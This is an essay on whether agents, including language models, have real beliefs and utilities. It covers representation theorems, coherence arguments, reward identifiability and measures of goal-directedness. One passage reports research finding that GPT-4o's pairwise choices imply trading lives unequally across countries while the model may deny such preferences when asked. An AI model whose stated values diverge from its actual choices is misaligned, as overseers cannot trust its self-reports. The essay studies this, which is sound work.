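In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) dispute the earlier inference that an agent who can be represented as having certain credences and utilities actually has them. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now thinks a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he strongly wants to endanger her,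 but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The representation theorem therefore still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

One can object that nobody could be in such a state, since a person's wants and preferences can't differ that much. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection relies on an extra assumption connecting preferences to the mind, and they ask what kind of assumption it is.

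If the claim that people maximise expected utility is an empirical one, the evidence is against it. Some people know that cockroaches are harmless and would still sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Many of us will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. In a 1979 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people preferred a sure 2,400 Israeli pounds to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × U(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U(2,500) and the second requires it to be smaller, so nobody with both preferences is maximising expected utility.

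Weaker empirical claims aren't much better, in their view. If the claim is that people approximately maximise expected utility, other theories at the same level of abstraction approximate people's behaviour more closely. If the claim is about what would be true of people who obeyed the axioms, there is no evidence for it, since there are many ways to become such a person. The claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires would be just as unsupported.

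Alternatively, we can define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. This makes the connection true by definition, but people who violate the axioms then have no utilities, and we have no reason to think the defined quantity is what anyone meant by desire.

The experimental evidence is about human beings, and somebody could build a machine that obeys the axioms. The examples of Holmes and the bank machine would still be a problem for it, and so would one from Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that credences aren't reducible to preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions about how likely various things are but has no preferences. If such a monk is possible, a credence isn't a feature of preference.

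In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List hold that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, because all of them figure in our best explanations. This is a better argument than the one from representation theorems, because it allows evidence other than choices. But Dietrich and List also reject the view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states, so their reasons for believing in preferences do not help us locate one in a brain.

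In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), Samir Okasha prefers to treat credences and utilities as psychologically real when the theory describes how people choose. But when it prescribes how they ought to choose, he thinks we can't do without the reading on which credences and utilities merely represent preferences. If utilities are real quantities that we could measure without looking at gambles, we need a reason why a rational person should maximise expected utility instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst case. We need no such reason if utilities merely represent her preferences, because we derive them from her preferences between gambles.

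*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* comes closest to what a designer wants. The realist it describes holds that credences and utilities are independent causes of preference, so that any admissible credences could combine with any admissible utilities. This is a claim about what would happen if one or the other changed, and it is false of some agents. An engineer can give the planner a new goal without changing its map. But each row in the table of responses combines what the agent "knows" about the route with where it is "trying" to go, so changing one and keeping the other means working out the whole table again. Even when the claim is true, the paper doesn't require the agent to multiply credences by utilities and add up the results, since credences and utilities could cause preferences in other ways.

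### Utility over histories

The discussion so far assumed that only some agents have preferences that fit a utility function. This is true only if we restrict what the function can score.

Rohin Shah shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any agent with a fixed policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over entire histories of the world. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what its policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. The agent then scores 1, the maximum, whatever happens. The same construction applies to a robot that only twitches and to a rock.

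After the edit to its central row, the table agent loops forever from three squares and reaches the northeast corner from the others. A utility function that scores only where the agent ends up has to count the loop and the corner as equally good, since the agent could have reached either from any square, and this seems like a strange preference. A utility function over histories fits the agent easily, but the same flexibility makes it useless for prediction, because we need to know the whole policy before we can write the function down.

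According to the popular coherence argument, we should expect capable agents to end up as expected utility maximisers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can repeat the same three swaps with it until its money runs out. Proponents generalise from such cases that agents whose choices don't fit expected utility will follow dominated strategies, meaning strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards than another available strategy would. On their view, capable agents would notice this and stop, or would lose out to others.

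Shah's construction shows that the argument needs a premise about what the agent cares about. An agent that pays to go round in circles loses money, but it hasn't made a mistake if it values going round in circles. If we add the premise that the agent values money, resources or some other feature of how things turn out, the argument does exclude some behaviour. But it does so mostly because of that premise, which doesn't follow from coherence alone.

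Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects to a different part of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy their axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but not that agents who violate them follow dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no other theorem shows this either. He thinks completeness is the hardest axiom to defend with this argument.

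Suppose a graduate can't decide between a job in law and a job in teaching. She doesn't regard them as equally good, because an extra £1,000 on the law salary wouldn't settle the matter. If she holds the better-paid law offer, swaps it for teaching, and then swaps teaching for the ordinary law offer, she loses £1,000 for nothing. She can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid law job, she would then refuse the ordinary one. Nobody can exploit her, even though she still has no preference between law and teaching.

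John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent has a reason to fill in the gaps in its preferences. For example, an agent might judge meals by taste and health, and accept a swap only if the new meal is no worse on either. A coin toss will decide which of two swaps it is offered. One gains 3 units of taste and loses 1 of health, while the other gains 3 of health and loses 1 of taste. If the agent waits for the toss, it will refuse whichever swap comes up. If it commits beforehand to accepting either, it expects to gain 1 unit of taste and 1 of health. After enough such commitments, it will act as though it had a fixed rate of exchange between the two.

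I find this more convincing as an account of where some agents will end up than as a defence of the original argument. It applies only to agents that can bind themselves in advance and that meet the right opportunities, and Thornley's graduate, following her rule, hasn't chosen a dominated strategy in the choices she actually faced. It also doesn't fix the rate of exchange, since an agent would accept both swaps at any rate between one-third and three units of health for a unit of taste. Two agents could therefore make the same commitment and still want different things later.

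Even a completely successful coherence argument would be only about an agent's choices. The table agent in its original form, for example, is perfectly coherent. A better argument for expecting capable agents to have compact goals is that a table covering every situation takes up too much room. That argument relies on limits of memory and computation, not on the threat of exploitation.

### Utilities fitted to language models

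Researchers can look for a utility function in both a large language model's choices and its internal workings. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Asking about all nearly 125,000 pairs would have taken a lot of computation, so after an initial random batch they concentrated on pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and on outcomes they had seldom compared.

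Real choices are noisy, so the team fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's method in a useful way. The distances between utilities come from how reliably the model chooses, and no gambles are involved. The researchers could therefore test whether the value of a gamble equals the average value of its outcomes, which holds automatically if one derives utilities from gambles.

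Larger models did better on nearly every test of coherence. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one the penny trader exploits. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, both when the odds were stated and when the model had to estimate them, as with an election. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities still don't explain many of the answers.

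The results that drew the most attention were exchange rates. The researchers fitted curves on which each doubling of a quantity adds the same amount of utility, and used them to compare numbers of lives in different countries. On this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. The values we attribute to the model can therefore depend on whether we go by its pairwise choices or by what it says it values, just as the beliefs we attribute to the walker could depend on whether we go by her words or her umbrella.

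Some of this structure may come from the method. Asking each question in both orders cancels a bias towards whichever option comes first, but it also hides that bias. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all outcomes, even though it hadn't compared them. And a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't decline to rank two outcomes, so the format makes it hard to detect the kind of gap that Thornley describes.

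Later studies disagree about how stable such preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the cultural values that researchers attribute to language models and found that answers shifted a great deal with the format of the question, and that small changes in method could change the conclusion. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung, 2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did in a virtual environment, including when a choice carried costs or rewards. Stated preferences and behaviour correlated reliably, more so in some models than in others, but answers to a questionnaire about the models' own welfare changed when the researchers reworded the prompts. A model may well have fairly steady preferences about some things and make up its answers about others, in which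 case a single utility function over 500 outcomes would mix the two.

Mazeika and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained a probe to predict the outcome's fitted utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so much of the information about the ranking is present before the model has a second outcome to compare. The model may not use that information when it chooses, since a network's activity contains plenty of information that plays no part in a given answer.

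Changing the utilities would be stronger evidence, and the paper reports an attempt to do so. The team simulated an assembly of citizens, using profiles from US census data, and retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The paper presents this as control of the model's utilities, in contrast to methods that only modify its behaviour. But the retraining adjusted the whole network until it gave the desired answers, which changed the model's choices without showing which internal state, if any, had encoded its utilities. After retraining, the model picked its highest-utility outcome in 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%.

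Describing an agent in terms of expected utility also requires its credences, and these can depend on how one asks. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a label applies to a text and whether it doesn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1. When the researchers measured them by how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no", the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both a statement and its negation. When they asked it to write its probabilities down, the average error fell to 0.122. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, was off by 0.064.

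Li and colleagues mention other work in which GPT-5 passed a test of this kind almost perfectly, so the size of the problem varies with the model. For Qwen, though, the two methods give different credences for the same question at the same time. Anyone who wants to calculate Qwen's expected utilities has to choose which credences to use, and the model's preferences between outcomes don't determine that choice.

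## Inferring beliefs and goals from imperfect behaviour

Representation theorems apply only to agents whose choices always fit their preferences. People forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, so anyone inferring someone's goals from their behaviour has to decide which actions were mistakes. But whether an action was a mistake depends on what the person was trying to achieve.

A man uses the same vending machine every day. It sells crisps, nuts and chocolate, and he always buys the crisps, which are at eye level. His friends think he likes nuts better and just takes whatever is in front of him. His purchases fit that theory, but they fit equally well if he likes crisps best.

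### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to work out an agent's reward function from what it does. They usually assume that the agent chooses the best action, or that it mostly does and otherwise slips at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so the planner includes all of a person's skill and all of his biases. A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if

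p(R) = π

At least four pairs explain the man's policy of buying crisps.

| Description | Crisps | Nuts | Chocolate | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His friends' theory | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Buys what is at eye level unless it scores 0 |
| Perfect planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | Buys the item with the highest score |
| Perfectly bad planner | −1 | 0 | 0 | Buys the item with the lowest score |
| Fixed habits | 0 | 0 | 0 | Buys crisps whatever the scores |

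The best snack to buy him depends on which theory is right. It is nuts if his friends are right, crisps if he is a perfect planner, and anything except crisps if he is a perfectly bad planner. If he has only habits, the choice makes no difference.

Watching him for longer doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the owner moves the nuts to eye level and the man starts buying nuts. We can still describe him as a perfect planner whose reward function gives 1 to whatever he buys in each arrangement of the machine, and we can adjust the other two rivals in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. Shah's utility function over histories kept the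 planner perfect and varied only the goal, but here the planner can vary too, so every goal fits the behaviour.

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, but the friends' theory cannot be much simpler than its three rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits a policy is enough to reconstruct that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, very little extra code produces any of the three rivals, so they are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. For fixed habits, a programmer stores the policy and adds a reward of zero. For the perfect planner, she gives 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, with a rule to pick the highest score. For the perfectly bad planner, she reverses the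 signs.

Sensible explanations can have their signs reversed too. If a planner and a reward function together fit someone's behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function, and the program that describes this pair is barely longer. We therefore can't tell a person's values from their exact opposites by preferring the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two limits to this result. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. And because human bias is so intricate, they conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than its rivals, but they don't prove it. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of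 a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Some agents are simpler. Suppose the grid planner described earlier has to cross a very large grid full of irregular obstacles. The shortest program for its moves would probably contain a map, a route-finder and a goal square, because a table of moves would be far longer. Someone could still label the whole program "fixed habits" and assign it a reward of zero, but the program would still contain the goal square.

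The perfectly bad planner is also like a program that stores costs and picks the lowest. Such a program does the same thing as one that stores rewards and picks the highest, and nobody would say that it wants to incur costs. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also reverse every planner, we change only the notation, by the test that showed Zynda's rival to be a change of notation. The harm comes from mixing the two notations, as when a helper sees −1 beside "crisps" and keeps the man away from them. Fixed habits are a real alternative, because if the score for chocolate rose to 5, a perfect planner would switch to chocolate, while a man with fixed habits would keep buying crisps.

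### When the planner is known

Knowing the planner removes much of this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same for several known planners. The agents it considers add up their rewards over time, giving each step's reward slightly less weight than the one before.

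One such change is potential shaping. We give every state s a number Φ(s), and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

new R = old R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, meaning the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for a halfway square and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the halfway square now earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping off it on the next move costs 10, which is worth 9 when discounted by one step. The bonus and the penalty cancel, so the agent has no new reason to visit the square or avoid it.

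Another change moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average reward. If a move takes a robot to the left or right room with equal chances, rewards of 4 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 8 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for agents that choose better actions more often according to either of two standard formulas, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution are the only changes that don't affect the policy. Many more changes make no difference to a perfect agent, because its policy shows only which actions are best. If we know the formula behind an imperfect agent's mistakes, we can also use them to infer how much worse the other actions are.

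This ambiguity about rewards matters only when the agent's environment changes. Suppose somebody repairs the floor so that the robot's move always takes it to the right room. That move is now worth 4 under one reward function and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment changes the results of an action, we can choose any average value for that action and some reward function will both give it that value and fit all the old behaviour. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on where the agent ends up. We can reduce this ambiguity by observing the agent in several environments, but we can't find out that way which planner the man at the vending machine has.

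### What interpreters assume

Every day, people judge whether someone's action reflects their aims or was a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". Interpretationists had proposed such assumptions decades earlier and regarded them as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

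Dennett's version is the intentional stance. We treat a system as rational, credit it with the beliefs it ought to have given what it has been able to find out and the desires it ought to have given its needs, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns we pick out this way are as real as any others. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the shorter description makes some errors. The man's purchases contain a real pattern by this standard. But all four descriptions of him contain the same pattern, so the fact that it is real doesn't settle how much of it is due to his goals.

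Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should take other people to be largely consistent and largely right about the world. David Lewis added constraints in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The beliefs and desires the interpreter attributes to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and should be roughly those we would have had if we had lived his life.

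These constraints rule out many interpretations. If the man at the vending machine had only habits and no desires, he would have no reason to buy anything. If he were a perfect planner and switched to nuts when the owner moved them to eye level, he would have to want whichever snack was at eye level, and hardly anyone wants that. Charity also helps with Aumann's example of the man whose wife needs an operation. If her doctors have told him that her chances are even, an interpreter should assign him a credence of 0.5 that she will live, and can then infer from his bets that money would be worth four times as much to him if she lived.

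Davidson argues that the constraints are principled, and don't just describe how we like to see one another, because nobody could have beliefs without meeting them to some degree. If a woman had almost no true beliefs about umbrellas, we would have no grounds for saying that her beliefs were about umbrellas. This is a good argument for some charity, but it doesn't establish how much. As long as the crisps stay at eye level, Davidson's principle favours saying that the man likes crisps, because that attributes no mistake to him. Lewis's principle is compatible with the theory held by the man's friends, because we too might grab what was in front of us.

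Interpreters also have different standards of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. If charity means finding someone rational by the interpreter's own standards, two competent interpreters could reach different conclusions about the same person.

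When we interpret another person, we can reasonably guess what they want by asking what we would want in their place, because their mind probably works much like ours. We have much less reason to guess this way about other systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog near unattended food. We can predict what the dog will do from its beliefs. We can also infer its beliefs from its actions, because we already know dogs want food. With an AI system, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so many combinations of the two would explain what it does.

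Lewis and Dennett disagreed about what to conclude if two good interpretations both satisfied the constraints. Lewis said that if two perfect solutions differed in more than fine details, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Dennett accepted that two quite different interpretations could do equally well, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. Some indeterminacy is harmless. For example, a man who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on a flat surface. But if Dennett is right about larger differences, an agent's goal can be indefinite in the very respect a designer needs to know about.

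### Stored answers and language models

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) uses an imaginary machine to test whether behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine could pass for an intelligent person for the full hour, but Block thought it had no intelligence.

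Dennett's, Davidson's and Lewis's constraints don't exclude this machine if they apply only to what it says, because its remarks are consistent, mostly true and sensible for someone with ordinary desires. Interpretationists can answer that no such machine could exist. If the judge could choose among 1,000 sensible sentences at each of 30 turns, the programmers would need 10⁹⁰ entries for the last turn alone, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect any real system that converses well to contain something better than a list. But this answer implies that when we attribute beliefs to a system because it converses well, we are already relying on an assumption about what is inside it.

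Another answer is to accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel comes close to this in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism is the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on fairly easily observed facts, not on the brain or the low-level workings of the mind. Schwitzgebel counts Dennett and Davidson as superficialists, and points out that on their views even a solid lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who believes it. His own version also requires the right conscious experiences, so an unconscious list wouldn't fully qualify as a believer.

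Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she is outgoing, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do. He argues that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer, and that we care about the underlying machinery only so far as it supports these things. This is a sensible account of why we ask what a friend thinks of our clothes, but a designer who wants to change what a system will do has to care about the machinery that supports its behaviour.

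Block's machine has no small part that determines what it appears to want. Suppose it talks as if it longs to visit Venice. To make it long for Rome instead, an engineer would have to rewrite every conversation in which travel might come up. So even if interpretationists are right that the machine wants to see Venice, the engineer has no particular state to edit. The same is true of the agent that moves around a grid by following a table.

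Language models are much smaller than Block's list, so they must produce their conversations in some other way. Some writers still treat them as cultural technologies, more like libraries than people, and hold that the models' sentences get their meaning from the human texts in their training data. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view against the objection that models often write entirely new sentences. They find it harder to explain how a model could refer to something new. Suppose a model coins a name for a new building and keeps using it. No earlier text used the name, so its reference can't simply have come from one. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the library view can cover such cases only by becoming more complicated and less predictive than the hypothesis that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If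 interpretationism is true, being simpler and more predictive is evidence for that hypothesis. Representationalists can accept that the hypothesis predicts well and still ask whether the model contains the right representations.

Schwitzgebel expects people will want to talk about what robots and language models "think" long before anyone agrees whether they are conscious. He suggests the word "belief*" for a state that has everything belief requires except conscious experience. A language model could have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently said so when asked and drew on the fact when it was relevant. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested for something similar by fitting simple models to language models' choices, and found a weak form of it, limited to particular decisions.

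*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes more cautiously from Dennett's criterion that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. Block's machine is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that usefulness guarantees agency. To use the weaker claim, we need a way to measure how useful it is to treat a system as an agent.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

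Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two ways of explaining a system. A device responds to its inputs according to a fixed rule, and an agent picks actions that serve a goal, with some random errors. Let D be the average probability that the devices the observer considers would behave as the system did, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand. Let A be the same average for agents with various goals. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

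P(agent, given the behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

A thermostat is a borderline case for the intentional stance, because the rule "start heating if the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". By contrast, a network trained to choose moves in the board game Go consists of a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can describe much of what it does by saying that it wants to win. Orseau and colleagues count it as a good candidate for the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the current position.

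One test of the method used a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. When the system ran in circles, its behaviour was more than 200 million times as probable under the device description as under the agent description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its behaviour more than 900 times as probable as the device description did. The method can also tolerate mistakes. It still clearly favoured the agent description for a system that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough.

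The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the system seemed to head for one balloon and then switch goals. The observer classified it as a device unless the possible agents included ones that switch goals. Both descriptions also treat errors as random. But a person who always takes what is at eye level makes the same error every time, and the method could misclassify this as a goal or as a device's fixed rule, depending on which goals and rules the observer had listed.

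MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of success that an agent could have at the goal, they find the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its degree of competence. The score comes from whichever of these policies, q, best predicts what the system does:

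MEG = max over q of the average of [log q(action) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions, the logarithm is natural, and one adds up the terms if there are several decisions.

For example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is also 80%, and random guessing would give 50%, so the score is

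0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that can't affect whether it gets the cheese scores zero.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's movements perfectly whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it. This mouse is another example of the perfectly bad planner. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. That would be sensible for the mouse, but it also requires assuming that agents are better than chance at getting what they want.

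If we don't know the goal, the method can search a set of utility functions for the one that scores highest. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a grid where they could change the size of the rewarded area. As they enlarged it, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. An engineer who used the best-fitting goal to predict what the agent would do if someone blocked those squares could easily be wrong.

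The set of goals must also exclude the system's own actions. Otherwise, as with Shah's twitching robot, any system that acts predictably gets the highest possible score. So MacDermott and colleagues don't think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be very informative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could put cream cheese in the maze to see whether the mouse goes for that, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested. They also point out that if two mice compete, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal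 model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would accept part of this, since they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer a precise goal from the score. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also relies only on outward behaviour, accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

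More recent measures try to separate a system's goal from its ability to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with the best it could do if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that it did so, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. For example, a model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. This is a practical way to study the planner separately from the goal. But one has to estimate the model's abilities from other tasks, and the estimates will be too low if the model didn't fully use its abilities on those tasks either.

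A system can also fail because it has false beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore judges an agent's behaviour against the agent's own beliefs about its surroundings, as well as against the facts. This required looking inside the agent for those beliefs.

### New situations

All these measures depend on the situations in which the system was observed. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference in their first move leads them to spend their time in different places. A description that predicts well in familiar situations may fail in new ones, where a designer most needs it.

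Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this can happen even if the agent is perfectly rational and we know its goal. Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to get the best average outcome. A patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system has learned exactly how patients fare on each treatment, so its expectations about familiar patients are correct. Its designers then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the system might have, both of which match everything it has seen.

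| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

The system chooses B for familiar patients whichever model it has. For patients on the second drug, it will choose B with one model and A with the other. The models differ on what would happen to people with naturally poor blood pressure if the drug improved it, and nothing the system has seen or done so far provides evidence about that.

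In other cases, past behaviour does rule out some choices. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can be sure that a system of this kind will avoid a particular action after an outside change of this sort. Being sure is generally easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data. They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its decisions as harmful or fair.

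An interpretationist can reply that this is a problem about evidence. On interpretationism, what a system believes depends on everything it would do, including in situations that haven't come up yet. The two possible medical systems would treat patients on the second drug differently, so they have different beliefs, and the designers haven't found out which system they have. The interpretationist can add that predictions from belief and desire are often correct in new situations. We predict that a friend who wants to catch a train will run if she is late, even if we have never seen her run.

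The reply is a good defence of interpretationism as an account of what beliefs are. But if a system's beliefs depend partly on what it would do in untested situations, the designers need some other way to find out what it believes before they can use those beliefs to predict what it will do there. They could rely on knowing what people are like in the friend's case. For the medical system, they could try it on patients who take the second drug, which might do lasting harm, or look inside it for whatever represents the effect of blood pressure.

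## Belief: whether it is a separate state that guides action

Designers who look inside the medical system for its belief about blood pressure assume that it has this belief in a form they could find, and perhaps correct, without disturbing its other beliefs. People assume much the same about one another when they say that someone has forgotten one thing or changed her mind about another. In 1990 three philosophers argued that if human minds resemble certain neural networks, this assumption is false and nobody has any beliefs.

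### The argument from shared weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, say that in folk psychology, the ordinary understanding of the mind, every belief has a meaning and helps cause other beliefs and behaviour. (William Ramsey is not the Frank Ramsey who showed how to measure credences.) Ordinary people also take beliefs to be functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain, lose or act on one separately from the rest.

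In their example of losing a belief, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He has forgotten nothing else. He had to know something about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief, but given that background, he can gain or lose it without gaining or losing any others.

Alice's case concerns which of her desires made her act. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she goes to her office, where she could do both. We readily accept that only her wish to see the assistant moved her on this occasion, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. The same question arises about beliefs in the case of Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the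 train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Many older psychological models of memory fit these cases well. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts in it. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others, or check whether a particular search reached it.

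Ramsey and colleagues trained a different kind of network, with 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, so that "dogs have fur" became 1100001100001111, and trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions it had not been trained on, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

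If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this network stores all its information in 68 connection weights and five biases, which are adjustable numbers attached to the hidden and output units. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, each of which also affects many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of dogs having fur played any part in its answer about cats having paws. They also trained a second network on the same 16 propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". Adding that proposition to a semantic network would mean adding one node, but the weights of these two networks differ in many places, and no particular difference is the record about fish.

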